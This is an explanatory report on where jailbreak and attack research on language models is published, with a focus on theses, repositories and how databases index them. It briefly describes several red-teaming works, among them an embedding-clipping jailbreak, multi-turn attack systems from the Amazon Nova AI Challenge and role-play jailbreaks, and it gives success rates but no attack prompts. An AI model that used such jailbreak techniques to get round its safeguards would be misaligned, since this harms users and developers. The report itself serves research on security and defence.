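# Jailbreak and attack research in theses and repositories: how much there is, and who misses it

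## What is attack research outside conferences, and where is it kept?

Attack research is the part of AI security that finds, builds or tests ways to make an AI system fail or misbehave. Companies, universities and independent testers do it, and defenders depend on it because developers can seldom fix a weakness that nobody has described. It usually appears in conference papers or on arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before peer review. Some of it is kept elsewhere, in master's and doctoral theses, university archives and national collections, and sometimes in languages other than English. No study appears to have directly measured how much of this other work exists, or how much of it people miss when they review the literature or watch for new attacks.

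### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial examples

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a vision system might mistake an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign.

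Authors draw the boundaries between types of attack differently. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define a jailbreak by its purpose, getting round restrictions on a model's outputs. They define prompt injection by its mechanism, the mixing of untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. One attack can fit both definitions. Names for particular techniques are even less consistent. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on large language models (LLMs), reports that researchers give different names to the same jailbreak idea, which makes this work harder to find by keyword.

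### Grey literature and the dispute over preprints

Librarians use the term grey literature for documents released outside commercial and journal publishing, such as theses, reports and blog posts. The standard definition, written at a 1997 conference and clarified in 2004, covers what government, academic, business and industrial bodies produce without the control of commercial publishers, "where publishing is not the primary activity of the producing body". For *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*, Schöpfel (2011) asked information specialists and scientists about this definition. Of the 108 who responded, more than 60% thought it still useful, but only 11% thought it needed no revision. His own version adds, among other things, that the material must be good enough for a library or university archive to collect. He uses that requirement to separate master's and doctoral theses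 from undergraduate work, so a bachelor's project on jailbreaks may not count as grey literature under his definition.

Schöpfel found that librarians mostly agree that theses are grey literature, but he left open whether preprints (papers that their authors put online before or without peer review) are too. Schöpfel and Prost (2019), in *Out of Scope?*, list preprints as grey literature alongside theses. Software engineers who follow *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* (2019) in effect do the same, because it defines grey literature as anything without formal peer review or formal publication. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) takes the other side, acknowledging that some people regard arXiv preprints as grey but including them because so much timely computer science appears there.

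Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, examined 446 literature reviews from 2011 to 2018 and found that only 150 defined grey literature at all. Some used more than one definition: 108 listed document types, 75 referred to the absence of peer review and 40 to origin among practitioners. The definition matters a great deal for attack research because, if preprints count as grey, a reviewer can draw heavily on grey literature without opening a single thesis. Theses and preprints therefore need separate counts.

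### Why conferences and arXiv are the usual channels

Computer scientists publish much of their peer-reviewed work at conferences, which have fixed deadlines and usually decide faster than journals. Speed matters especially in attack research because developers patch and replace their models, so a finding can be out of date before a journal publishes it. Posting to arXiv removes most of the remaining wait. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of information leaks in preprint files, states that researchers use preprint servers to share results immediately and to get a dated record that establishes authorship and priority. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv has long been the main channel for circulating papers before peer review in computer science and several neighbouring fields.

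Reviews of research on attacking language models tend to draw on the places where the field usually publishes. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of such attacks, uses 932 arXiv papers from a database run by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of methodological mistakes in LLM security research, uses 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences. Neither collection could include a thesis that exists only in a university archive, so neither can show how much research it leaves out.

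Under its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv typically accepts theses if their results are new and of interest to professional researchers. It tells master's students to consult their advisor before submitting, and it typically rejects undergraduate research and course projects.

Submitting to arXiv has also become harder. Since October 2025, according to arXiv's notice *Attention Authors* (2025), review articles and position papers in computer science must be accepted after peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. This applies to a student who wants to turn a thesis's literature chapter into a survey. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, whereas a university email address used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has also required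 papers to be in English or come with a full English translation, Feder reported in *Physics Today*. A supervisor who already publishes on arXiv can endorse a student in minutes. Students whose supervisors don't, or who wrote in a language such as Czech or Portuguese, have more reason to leave their theses in the university's repository.

### Four things called repositories

The word "repository" causes much confusion here, because four different things go by it.

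An institutional repository is a university's online archive of its own theses and papers. A national repository is a country-wide archive or portal for records from many institutions. The Czech Republic has one for grey literature, called NUŠL, which hosts the slides of Schöpfel and Prost. A preprint server such as arXiv takes papers directly from authors anywhere, and *LLM in the Middle* is referring to such servers when it criticizes "repositories with no peer review process". On a code-hosting site such as GitHub, a repository is a folder of software and data. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) uses the word in this sense in its subtitle, which mentions "Code Repository Quality". A web search that combines "jailbreak" with "repository" will therefore return a lot of software.

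These categories overlap in practice. HAL, a French open archive, accepts research documents from France or abroad, published or not, so it serves as both an archive and a preprint server. The Stanford Digital Repository, an institutional repository, has invited Stanford's computer scientists to deposit the review and position papers that arXiv no longer accepts without peer review. Some student work never enters a university's main repository. *Wait! What was the question again?* (Lu, 2024), an undergraduate project report at Edinburgh, proposed a defence against jailbreaks and is kept in a project archive on the School of Informatics website.

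The same document can also have several records. Schöpfel's *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* is held in HAL and also has an entry in CORE, a service that gathers records from repositories around the world. Adding up records across services would count such a paper twice.

### How a thesis drops out of sight

For a thesis to influence later work, a student has to write it, someone has to deposit it, and the university has to open it to the public. An index, meaning a searchable database of publication records, then has to harvest its record. After that, a search has to find it, it has to meet a review's criteria, and an author has to cite it. Modest losses at each step can compound into a large one. To illustrate with invented rates, if 90% of theses passed each of the six steps after writing, 53% would reach the end; if 70% did, 12% would.

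In *Demystifying LLM Attacks And Defense*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, Xu (2024) tested nine attack methods and seven defences on three language models. The project ran from October 2023 to the thesis defence on 18 June 2024. While a thesis like this is in progress, the only public trace of it may be a line on a department's website. For example, the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Theses* page lists jailbreak topics for bachelor's and master's students and marks each one as available or reserved. The list doesn't show whether a reserved topic ever becomes a finished thesis.

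Deposit can depend on one person remembering to do it. In *How does your IR accept submissions?*, an October 2025 post to a mailing list on electronic theses, Skoog (2025) said that his repository took papers by email, sometimes from students with faculty copied in and sometimes from faculty directly. Xu's thesis did reach the Delft repository. Its catalogue page gives the title, the author's surname and initial, a mentor and one committee member, the faculty and degree programme, the language, the graduation date, the abstract and a PDF. It shows no subject keywords, no DOI (an identifier that keeps working when web addresses change), no date of deposit or release, and no licence beyond the words "License info not available". It also doesn't link to any related publication, although a note in the thesis mentions that the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted part of the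 work for its 2024 conference.

Other universities record different details. The University of Massachusetts Dartmouth's record for *Applying statistical measures of belief* (Faith, 2025) has a DOI, an open licence and a usage counter showing 13 views of the record and 4 views or downloads of the file. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives permanent links to two jailbreak theses, *Generation, Detection, and Evaluation of Role-play based Jailbreak attacks* (Johnson, 2024) and *Adversarial Prompt Transformation for Systematic Jailbreaks of LLMs* (Awoufack, 2024), but dates them only by month and attaches different reuse terms to each. Aalborg University's page for *Security Alignment of Large Language Models via Jailbreaking Attacks* (Jacobsen, 2025) leaves the submission date blank, though the thesis's title page gives a completion date of 4 June 2025.

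Missing dates matter most because of embargoes. An embargo is a period during which a university holds a thesis but keeps the file, and sometimes the record too, from the public. Students request embargoes to protect a forthcoming paper, a patent application or a company's confidential data. Having found a working attack on a commercial product is another reason to request one. A graduation date shows when the examiners met, but without a release date, an outsider cannot tell whether the thesis became public the next day or two years later.

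Harvesting is the automatic copying of catalogue records from many repositories into one index. *The Open Archives Initiative Protocol for Metadata Harvesting* (Lagoze, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2002) sets out the common method, known as OAI-PMH. The index's operator runs a program called a harvester, which requests records over the web, such as all those changed since a given date. The repository's server returns them as structured text, with fields such as title, author, subject, description and date. The harvester copies only these records, which normally include a link to the thesis, and the thesis itself stays in its repository. According to Dublin Core, the organisation behind the basic record format, the 2002 version is still current and has made possible search services spanning thousands of collections.

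A harvested record can be incomplete or misleading. A field that the university left empty will be empty in the index unless the operator fills it from another source. Each record's datestamp marks its latest change, not its first deposit, so a librarian who corrects a typing error in an old abstract can make a thesis look new to a harvester. The specification's own sample, a record for an arXiv paper, has a date of 14 December 2001 in its description and a datestamp of 28 February 2002. Some repositories keep no list of deletions, so a withdrawn record disappears from the server's responses but may remain in the index. Harvesting a repository subject by subject can also miss records, since the protocol does not require every item to belong to a subject group.

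Whether a search finds an indexed record depends on the record's wording. Xu's title uses "LLM Attacks" rather than "jailbreak", so a title search for "jailbreak" will miss it. The abstract does use "jailbreak", but the Delft page surrounds the word with formatting code for italics. A search engine that ignores punctuation will still find it, but a literal search for "jailbreak attacks" will fail because a stray bracket separates the two words.

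Reviewers may then discard what they have found, which is ordinary practice. Even in a study of grey literature, Kamei and colleagues screened papers and removed 995 for lack of peer review and 120 because they were not in English. These rules suited their purpose, since they were looking for reviews in good journals and conferences. In a review of jailbreaks, the same rules would exclude nearly every thesis, regardless of quality.

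Kamei and colleagues found that 49% of the web links to grey literature in the reviews they examined no longer worked, a problem that a DOI or another permanent link helps prevent. Xu's master's thesis has another citation problem, because a peer-reviewed conference paper covers the same experiments. A researcher who can choose between the two will probably cite the paper, so the thesis goes uncited while part of its content circulates under another title.

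## How much jailbreak and attack research appears first in a thesis?

We have no direct measurement of how much of this research appears first in a thesis, so the evidence comes from individual cases. At least one student released a paper before the thesis, but in most cases it is unclear from public records which version came first.

The share of attack works that exist as a thesis, whatever other versions they have, is easy to confuse with the share that appeared first as a thesis. A work appeared first as a thesis if the thesis was the earliest version the public could read. If a student posts a study to arXiv in February and submits it as a thesis in June, the study counts towards the first share but not the second.

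Let t be the share of attack works that have a thesis version, and e the share of those that had already come out in another form. The share that appeared first in a thesis is then t × (1 − e). If p is the share of these thesis-first works that later became papers, the share that exists only as theses is t × (1 − e) × (1 − p). A reviewer who reads only papers will miss all of this last group.

In an example with invented rates, 200 of 1,000 attack works have a thesis version (t = 20%). If 40% of those 200 had already come out as preprints or papers (e = 40%), the thesis came first for 120 works, or 12% of the total. If half of those 120 later became papers (p = 50%), the other 60 (6% of the total) exist only as theses. If e were 90% instead, the thesis would have come first for only 20 works, but repositories would still hold the same 200 theses. Counting theses in repositories therefore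 helps to estimate t, but not e or p.

### What a direct measurement would need

The denominator would be a list of distinct attack works from a fixed period, compiled without favouring any type of document. One possible model is *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), which counts the attack and defence papers cited in SoKs ("systematization of knowledge" papers, which organise existing security research).

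These counts vary widely with the topic. An SoK on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, while another, on mistakes in evaluating black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. A 2025 SoK on guardrails against jailbreaks cites 35 attack papers and 58 defence papers. One added thesis would make up 5% of the attack papers in the shortest of these lists and 0.6% in the longest, so measuring the share of theses would require pooling many lists or building a new one.

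Estimating the share of jailbreak and attack research that appears first in a thesis would require a fair total, made by combining repository records with paper databases and merging the duplicates. An SoK limited to conferences and arXiv would leave out theses kept only in university archives, as would a well-known list of 13,697 adversarial-example papers on arXiv. Comparing two independent searches could also give a rough idea of how much both had missed.

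To count the works that appeared first in a thesis, a researcher would need every version of each work and the date each version became public. arXiv shows a date for every version of a preprint, but university records often lack a release date. Matching versions is also laborious, because titles change between a thesis and a paper, and the paper usually has more authors.

The researcher would also have to decide what counts as one work, because that choice can change whether a given thesis is classed as the first place its research appeared.

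### One thesis, two papers

Xu's Delft thesis has two main parts, which became public by different routes. One compares nine attacks and seven defences, and the other introduces Clip, a technique that makes a particular kind of attack more reliable.

The comparison came out as a paper before it appeared in a thesis. A preprint was on arXiv by February 2024, about four months into a project that lasted nearly eight. Xu defended the thesis on 18 June, and the conference version, *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), followed in August. Xu says in the thesis that it incorporates a paraphrased version of the paper.

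Clip, by contrast, probably appeared in the thesis first. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* appeared on arXiv in July 2024, the month after Xu defended the thesis. Its abstract closely follows the second half of the thesis abstract and adds that, in one setting, Clip raised the attack's success rate from 62% to 83%. If Delft released the thesis immediately after the defence, readers could have found Clip there two to six weeks before the preprint appeared.

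Even this is uncertain, because Delft's record for Xu's thesis gives no release date. The title page says an electronic version "is available" in the Delft repository, but it also describes the defence as still to come, so Xu must have written that line before the defence.

Xu's thesis contains one work that was already on arXiv and another that probably appeared first in the thesis. A count of whole theses would probably classify it as paper-first. Counting each contribution separately is better for attack research, because a defender needs to know when each technique became public, and a thesis can easily contain more than one.

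### Why the date on a title page can mislead

Judging by the dates alone, a thesis from NOVA University Lisbon seems to be a much clearer example of a thesis coming first. *Reward-based Multi-turn LLM Jailbreak* (Soares, 2025) presents an automated system for finding jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation. Its title page is dated March 2025. The related preprint, *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025), lists Soares among its ten authors and dates from October 2025, seven months later.

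Both works came out of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a university competition. Five teams trained coding assistants to resist misuse, and five others, including NOVA's RedTWIZ team, tried to break them. After three tournaments, the organisers chose the teams for a final round.

In the thesis, Soares describes how the team assembled its attacks for that final round and compares them with those from the tournaments. NOVA LINCS (2025), the research centre behind the team, did not announce that RedTWIZ was a finalist until 4 July 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the results on 23 July, with RedTWIZ as a runner-up. At least part of the thesis was therefore very probably written months after March. Soares may have filled in the title page of the university's thesis template early and never updated it.

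Soares reproduces an overview diagram of the RedTWIZ system and credits it to a numbered reference, presumably a version of the team's paper. Horal and colleagues include the same diagram, with an identical caption except for the section numbers. So the diagram also indicates that some version of the paper existed before Soares finished the thesis.

The thesis could still predate the October preprint, because the paper seems to have had earlier versions. According to NOVA LINCS, the organisers chose the finalists partly on the quality of their research papers, so the team had presumably written one by early July. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), the organisers' account from August, refers readers to team papers in the same proceedings. Soares could have taken the diagram from either version. *RedTreez*, a thesis by another team member, Paulo (2025), has a title page dated September 2025,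 and its abstract already cites a RedTWIZ paper.

The order therefore remains unknown. Settling it would require the dates when NOVA's repository released Soares's thesis and when the challenge proceedings went online.

This kind of error tends to bias any larger count in one direction. The month on a thesis's title page is usually earlier than the day the public can read the file, whereas an arXiv date is close to the day of release. A researcher who compares the two will overestimate the share of attack research that appears first in theses.

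Other theses also have conflicting dates. *Zero-Shot Detection of Jailbreaking Attempts in LLMs* (Rahman, Ankur and colleagues, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from BRAC University in Bangladesh, has October 2025 on its title page, but according to its approval page, the examiners accepted it in Fall 2024. The abstract mentions tests with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, so the current text cannot date from 2024. Anyone who used the approval date would place the work about a year too early.

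### The other dated cases

There are fewer clues about the remaining theses. Johnson and Awoufack both wrote their master's theses at MIT in 2024 under Lalana Kagal. A Malaysian university library also lists Awoufack's thesis but gives only the year, so a date can be less precise in one catalogue than in another.

Besides *Security Alignment of Large Language Models via Jailbreaking Attacks*, Aalborg University has a second relevant thesis from 2025, *Evaluating Roleplay Jailbreak Vulnerability and Defense in Open-Source LLMs*. It is 20 pages long and comes from an executive master's programme. Its submission date is also blank.

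*Multi-turn attacks for automated LLM red teaming*, also from 2025, comes from a joint European master's programme in AI and is in a Catalan research repository.

The University of Twente in the Netherlands publishes more precise dates for finished projects. Hartmans (2026) worked on *CyberBench* from August 2025 to 29 January 2026, and Boeve (2026) worked on *CaGeLLM* from October 2025 to 19 March 2026.

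In the table, "not shown" means that the university's public record page displays no such date. "Not known" means that the question is still open, so a preprint or paper may exist.

| Work | Date given for the thesis | Deposit or release date | First related preprint | Conference or proceedings version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, comparison study | 18 June 2024 (defence) | Not shown | February 2024 | August 2024 |
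| Xu, Clip | 18 June 2024 (defence) | Not shown | July 2024 | Not known |
| Soares | March 2025 (title page, doubtful) | Not known | October 2025 | Challenge proceedings, 2025 |
| Paulo | September 2025 (title page) | Not known | October 2025 | Challenge proceedings, 2025 |
| Johnson | May 2024 (issue) | Not shown | Not known | Not known |
| Awoufack | 2024 | Not shown | Not known | Not known |
| *Security Alignment of Large Language Models via Jailbreaking Attacks* | 4 June 2025 (completion) | Not shown | Not known | Not known |
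| *Evaluating Roleplay Jailbreak Vulnerability and Defense in Open-Source LLMs* | 2025 | Not shown | Not known | Not known |
| Faith | 2025 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Lu | 2024 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Rahman and colleagues | October 2025 (title page) or Fall 2024 (approval page) | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| *Multi-turn attacks for automated LLM red teaming* | 2025 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
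| Hartmans | 29 January 2026 (final project) | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Boeve | 19 March 2026 (final project) | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The sample has only 13 theses and is not random. Every thesis has an English title and an open web page, and most titles contain a word such as "jailbreak" or "attack". Two of the theses come from the same team. The sample has no doctoral theses. In computing, these often bring together papers the student has already published, so they would probably add more to the existence share than to the first-appearance share.

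No work in the table has a confirmed release date, so the number that appeared first as a thesis could fall anywhere in a very wide range. Of the 14 works, only Xu's comparison study definitely came out as a preprint before the thesis defence. Each of the other 13 could have appeared first as a thesis, and Clip probably did. Ten works have no known preprint or paper, and if none exists, all ten appeared first as theses. The result for this sample therefore depends mostly on searches for papers, which nobody has reported. Because the sample covers only theses, calculating a share of all attack research would also require a count of that research.

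Two preprints from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm present the opposite problem, since the papers are public but it is unclear whether there is a thesis. *CySecBench* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025) released a set of test prompts about cybersecurity in January 2025, and the same three researchers posted a preprint on a jailbreak method in March. The January preprint lists all three as members of KTH's Networked Systems Security Group, but doesn't show whether any of them was a student at the time. No matching KTH thesis has been found, so the table omits both preprints. If one is found, its release date would have to be compared with January for the prompts and March for the method.

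### How often do these theses become papers?

No one appears to have measured p, the share of thesis-first works that later become papers, for theses on attacking AI. A rate from a field such as medicine would be a poor substitute, because researchers there publish mainly in journals, while attack research mostly goes to conferences and arXiv.

Three of the 13 theses in the table, those by Xu, Soares and Paulo, belong to projects with a known paper. The others may have papers under different titles, so the publication rate could be higher than 23%.

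The RedTWIZ project also shows how much a rate can depend on the counting method. Horal and Pina, who are listed first on the preprint, also wrote master's theses in 2025, on planning attacks and on detecting jailbreaks, so at least four theses correspond to one preprint. The publication rate is four out of four if each student counts as having published, but one out of four if each paper can match only one thesis. The second method makes three theses look unpublished even though the students who wrote them share credit for the paper. Xu's case has the reverse problem, with two papers from one thesis.

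Delays are just as hard to average. The preprint of Xu's comparison study came out about four months before the defence, and the conference version about two months after it. The Clip preprint followed the defence by two to six weeks. An ordinary study of thesis publication, which looks only for papers that appear after graduation, would record the comparison study as published after a delay of two months. That would be a reasonable measure of whether the thesis led to a publication, but the public could already read the work about four months before Xu defended it.

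Some theses are also too recent to classify. Boeve finished in March 2026, so a paper could still be under review in December 2026. Counting such a thesis as unpublished would lower the publication rate. A better study would take every relevant thesis from a few universities in one graduation year, follow each for a fixed period such as two years, and count papers from before and after graduation separately. It would also have to include preprints that never reach a conference, since researchers in this field often first hear of an attack from a preprint.

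Experienced co-authors may explain why a paper sometimes comes before the thesis. Xu and the NOVA students all worked with such co-authors, who had their own reasons to publish quickly. A student who works with only a supervisor and then leaves for a job in industry has less help turning a 60-page thesis into a conference paper. This explanation is plausible, but 13 theses are too few to test it.

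### New attacks or tests of known ones?

A delay matters more if a thesis contains an attack that nobody has described before. Three of the 13 offer something new. Xu introduced Clip, Paulo designed an attack system for the RedTWIZ project, and Soares adapted a published method, FERRET, to multi-turn conversations. How new Soares's system is depends on how much weight one gives to the adaptation.

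Four others mainly test attacks that were already public. *Security Alignment of Large Language Models via Jailbreaking Attacks* applies an existing method in several languages, and *Evaluating Roleplay Jailbreak Vulnerability and Defense in Open-Source LLMs* examines a familiar type of jailbreak. Faith gave language models existing jailbreak prompts and analysed the answers with measures other researchers had designed to study moral beliefs. Johnson generated new examples of role-play jailbreaks, but the type was well known.

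Lu proposed a defence, and Rahman and colleagues built a detector. Both had to run known attacks to test their work, but whether that counts as attack research depends on how strictly the term is defined. Hartmans built a benchmark for security risks. The last three are harder to classify. The titles of Awoufack's and Boeve's theses suggest tools for generating attacks, and *Multi-turn attacks for automated LLM red teaming* covers a type of attack that its abstract describes as less studied, but none of this shows that the methods were new.

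All three theses with a clearly new method belong to projects that also produced a paper. This fits the idea that researchers tend to publish new attacks as papers quickly, while tests of known attacks are more likely to appear only in a thesis. The evidence is weak because the papers by Xu and the RedTWIZ team were also the easiest to find.

If the idea is right, the research that remains only in theses will consist largely of replications, comparisons and failed experiments. The theses in the table contain several results that would be hard to publish at a conference. Johnson found that most of the classifiers in the study could not accurately predict whether a role-play prompt would succeed. Soares trained a model to help select better attacks, but the success rate against Amazon's Nova Pro fell from 86.26% to 80.19%, and Soares describes the attempt as a failure. Either result could save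 another researcher from repeating the experiment, though neither gives an attacker a new tool.

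## Which databases and search engines index theses?

Other researchers can't benefit from a replication or failed experiment that exists only as a thesis unless they can find it. Scopus does not index theses, and Web of Science keeps them outside its main collection. Google Scholar, OpenAlex and the services that copy records from university repositories include both doctoral and master's theses, but it is hard for outsiders to tell which ones are missing. No one appears to have tested any of these services on a list of theses about attacking AI, so the best evidence comes from the services' documentation and from studies of theses in general.

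### Scopus and Web of Science

Scopus is a subscription database from the publisher Elsevier. An advisory board of academics chooses the journals, book publishers and conference series it covers. Elsevier's *Content policy and selection* excludes dissertations from Scopus's book coverage. Its *Content Coverage Guide*, with figures from March 2023, lists 13 document types, none of them a thesis. In *Policy Development and the SCOPUS Citation System* (2026), Rew, a long-standing board member, recalls that by 2021 the board had not seriously considered adding theses. He wondered about a partnership with ProQuest, which distributes dissertations. Later in 2021, Clarivate, the owner of Web of Science, bought ProQuest.

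A thesis can still appear in Scopus as a "secondary document", a record the database creates when an indexed paper cites something Scopus does not index. Scopus had about 227 million of these in 2023, compared with 90.6 million full records. A new thesis has no such record until an indexed paper cites it. Scopus covers preprints slightly better. It includes those posted since 2017 on selected servers, among them arXiv, and shows them in author profiles. However, it doesn't display a profile for an author who has only preprints, so a student with one arXiv paper and a thesis would have no visible profile.

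The Core Collection, the main part of Web of Science, also leaves out theses. In July 2023 Clarivate added a separate index with records for more than 5.6 million theses, announced in *ProQuest Dissertation & Theses Citation Index*. Every subscriber to the Core Collection gets this index automatically. A search of "All Databases" includes it by default, but a search of the Core Collection alone does not.

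The new index covers both master's and doctoral theses, according to Rutgers University Libraries' *ProQuest Dissertations & Theses Citation Index (Web of Science)*. It launched without the theses' reference lists, but Clarivate now advertises them in *The integration of ProQuest Dissertations & Theses Global*. Readers can use these lists to find a thesis through the papers it cites.

Published figures for the underlying collection differ. ProQuest's *Uncover the Undiscovered* reports over 6 million records, 4 million of them with full text, from more than 3,600 institutions, while Clarivate counts more than 4,100 universities. ProQuest's *Reach Millions of Researchers, Libraries, and Institutions Worldwide* reports over 250,000 additions a year, but the University of Edinburgh's *ProQuest Dissertations & Theses Global* (2024) gives about 70,000.

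ProQuest gets theses largely through arrangements with universities. *Can Google Scholar and Mendeley help to assess the scholarly impacts of dissertations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2019) described ProQuest's contributors as mostly North American. Only three of the 13 theses in the sample above come from North American universities, two from MIT and one from the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth.

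### Google Scholar

Google Scholar uses crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, to find anything that resembles scholarly work, and has no selection board. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* list dissertations as accepted documents and do not distinguish between doctoral and master's work. Google normally adds new papers several times a week, so a thesis on a well-configured website could be searchable soon after its release.

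The same guidelines help explain why some theses are missing. A page must show at least the full abstract without a login, and it should provide the title, author and year in machine-readable form. If any of the three is missing, Google's software ignores the other two and tries to infer the details from the document's layout. The blank submission dates on Aalborg University's two theses would cause this problem if the pages' machine-readable data also lack a year. Files must be no larger than 5 MB, which a thesis with many figures can exceed. Google asks repositories to upload larger files to its book search service.

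Errors elsewhere in a repository can keep a correctly recorded thesis out of Google Scholar. In *Google Scholar Indexing for Institutional Repositories* (2021), a presentation to French libraries, Westin of Google Scholar warned that the search engine stops including sites when it detects frequent errors in their records. One common error is giving the upload date as the publication date. A single bad setting in a university's repository software could therefore remove all of its theses from Google Scholar. *Invisible institutional repositories* (2012) had already linked low coverage of repositories to the format that most American repositories used for their records.

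In November 2018, Kousha and Thelwall roughly estimated how many theses Google Scholar covered. Google Scholar had about 6,650 of the 7,372 theses in the University of Glasgow's repository (90%) and 3,560 of the 3,691 at the London School of Economics (96%). It had only about 250,000 records from ProQuest, a year after ProQuest announced that Google Scholar would index half a million.

These estimates all come from searches limited to one website, and Google advises against using such searches to measure coverage. They count only the copy of each document that Google treats as the main one, and Google extrapolates the total from a small part of its index. Google recommends searching for several dozen titles individually instead. This would be easy to do for theses about jailbreaks, but no one seems to have published such a test.

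### OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar

OpenAlex, a free index of research, has become much more useful for finding theses. According to *xpac*, OpenAlex added more than 190 million works on 4 November 2025, including records from thousands of repositories. The additions are generally of lower quality, so OpenAlex leaves them out of results unless the user asks for them. Including them expands a search from about 278 million works to more than 470 million.

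According to more recent documentation, OpenAlex's *Repositories*, OpenAlex harvests about 5,000 repository addresses every day and compares each record with the works it already has, first by DOI and otherwise by title and author. If a record matches a paper, OpenAlex adds it as another copy of that paper. Otherwise it creates a new work, which is the usual result for a thesis without a published version.

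Whether a default search finds an unmatched thesis depends on when OpenAlex harvested it. Unmatched records that OpenAlex already held at the November 2025 changeover are hidden by default, while later ones go into the main index. Eleven of the 13 theses in the sample date from 2024 or 2025, and a default search will miss any that OpenAlex harvested before the changeover and couldn't match. The two theses from 2026, by Hartmans and Boeve, should appear in the main index if OpenAlex harvests the University of Twente's repository.

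Matching can also make theses harder to count. If a student gives a thesis and a paper the same title, OpenAlex may treat the thesis as another copy of the paper. This helps readers who want a free version, but the thesis no longer has its own entry.

OpenAlex's *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* reports corrections to 44 million works, many of which had listed no source or the wrong university's repository. Before that fix, a search limited to one university could miss its theses even when OpenAlex had them. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, considers OpenAlex the largest single source of academic works, matched perhaps only by Google Scholar, but notes that the added records have poorer descriptions.

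Semantic Scholar's coverage of theses is harder to assess. It began with computer science and engineering and later added data from Microsoft Academic, another free index (Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues, 2021, *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations’ COCI*). OpenAlex also inherited Microsoft Academic data, and its documentation describes the inherited records that came only from university repositories as unsystematic. Semantic Scholar's older theses are probably just as patchy. Microsoft Academic closed at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so jailbreak theses must have reached Semantic Scholar another way, if at all.

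### BASE, OpenAIRE and CORE

Three other free services gather records from repositories and let users limit a search to theses. Information Today's *European theses* compared them in August 2025. BASE, from Bielefeld University in Germany, had nearly 3.75 million theses among more than 435 million documents. Users can search it by country and then by university, but it has many duplicates and is incomplete. OpenAIRE, a European service, had nearly 2.6 million doctoral theses among more than 317 million documents, and it too lacks some universities.

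CORE, based in the UK, was the weakest of the three for this purpose. It can filter for theses but can't sort them by country, and it covered some universities only very partially or not at all. The figures for BASE and OpenAIRE aren't directly comparable, because only OpenAIRE's is explicitly limited to doctorates.

| Service | Doctoral theses | Master's theses | How it gets them | Main weakness for finding theses |
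|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus | No | No | Does not collect them | Theses appear only as cited references |
| Web of Science Core Collection | No | No | Does not collect them | Users must also search the ProQuest index |
| ProQuest index on Web of Science | Yes | Yes | From ProQuest, which works with universities | Strongest for North America |
| Google Scholar | Yes | Yes | Crawls websites | Depends on each university's web pages |
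| OpenAlex | Yes | Yes | Harvests repositories daily | Hides many older theses by default |
| Semantic Scholar | Probably some | Unclear | Partly from Microsoft Academic, now closed | No clear account of current coverage |
| BASE | Yes | If repositories supply them | Gathers repository records | Duplicates and missing theses |
| OpenAIRE | Yes | If repositories supply them | Gathers repository records | Missing universities |
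| CORE | Yes | If repositories supply them | Gathers repository records | Very uneven between universities |
| DART-Europe | Until February 2025 | Some, until February 2025 | Harvested repositories overnight | Closed |

### What studies of citations can show

The largest comparisons of these indexes count citations, because the full contents of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar are not freely available. Martín-Martín and colleagues started with 2,515 highly cited English-language documents from 2006, usually the top ten in each of 252 subjects. In May and June 2019 they searched six indexes for every document that cited them, and found 3,073,351 citations. For a fair comparison, they then kept only the 2,319 documents that all six indexes covered, which had 2,918,105 citations.

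Google Scholar found 88% of these citations, Microsoft Academic 60% and Web of Science 52%. In engineering and computer science, Google Scholar again found 88%, Scopus 61% and Web of Science 48%. Of all the citations, 26% were in Google Scholar alone.

An earlier study from the same group, *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018), compared the three indexes using 2,448,055 citations to 2,299 documents. Depending on the subject, 48% to 65% of the citations that only Google Scholar found came from sources other than journals, and 19% to 38% were not in English. A later summary by Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues, *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus: Which is best for me?* (2019), put the non-journal share at about 60%. That figure includes theses, books, preprints and conference papers, so the share for theses alone must be smaller.

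These studies are good evidence that Google Scholar covers much more than Scopus, but weak evidence about whether it has a particular master's thesis. The 2021 study counted a thesis only if it cited one of the chosen documents from 2006, which few jailbreak theses would do. The total also left out any thesis that none of the six indexes had, so the real share that Google Scholar finds is lower than 88%. The data are also older than OpenAlex and the ProQuest index on Web of Science.

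Kousha and Thelwall (2019) studied how often other documents cite theses. Their sample was 77,884 American doctoral dissertations from 2013 to 2017 that were both on ProQuest's website and in Google Scholar. About a fifth had been cited at least once. Because the sample included only dissertations that were already in Google Scholar, the study cannot show how many Google Scholar lacked.

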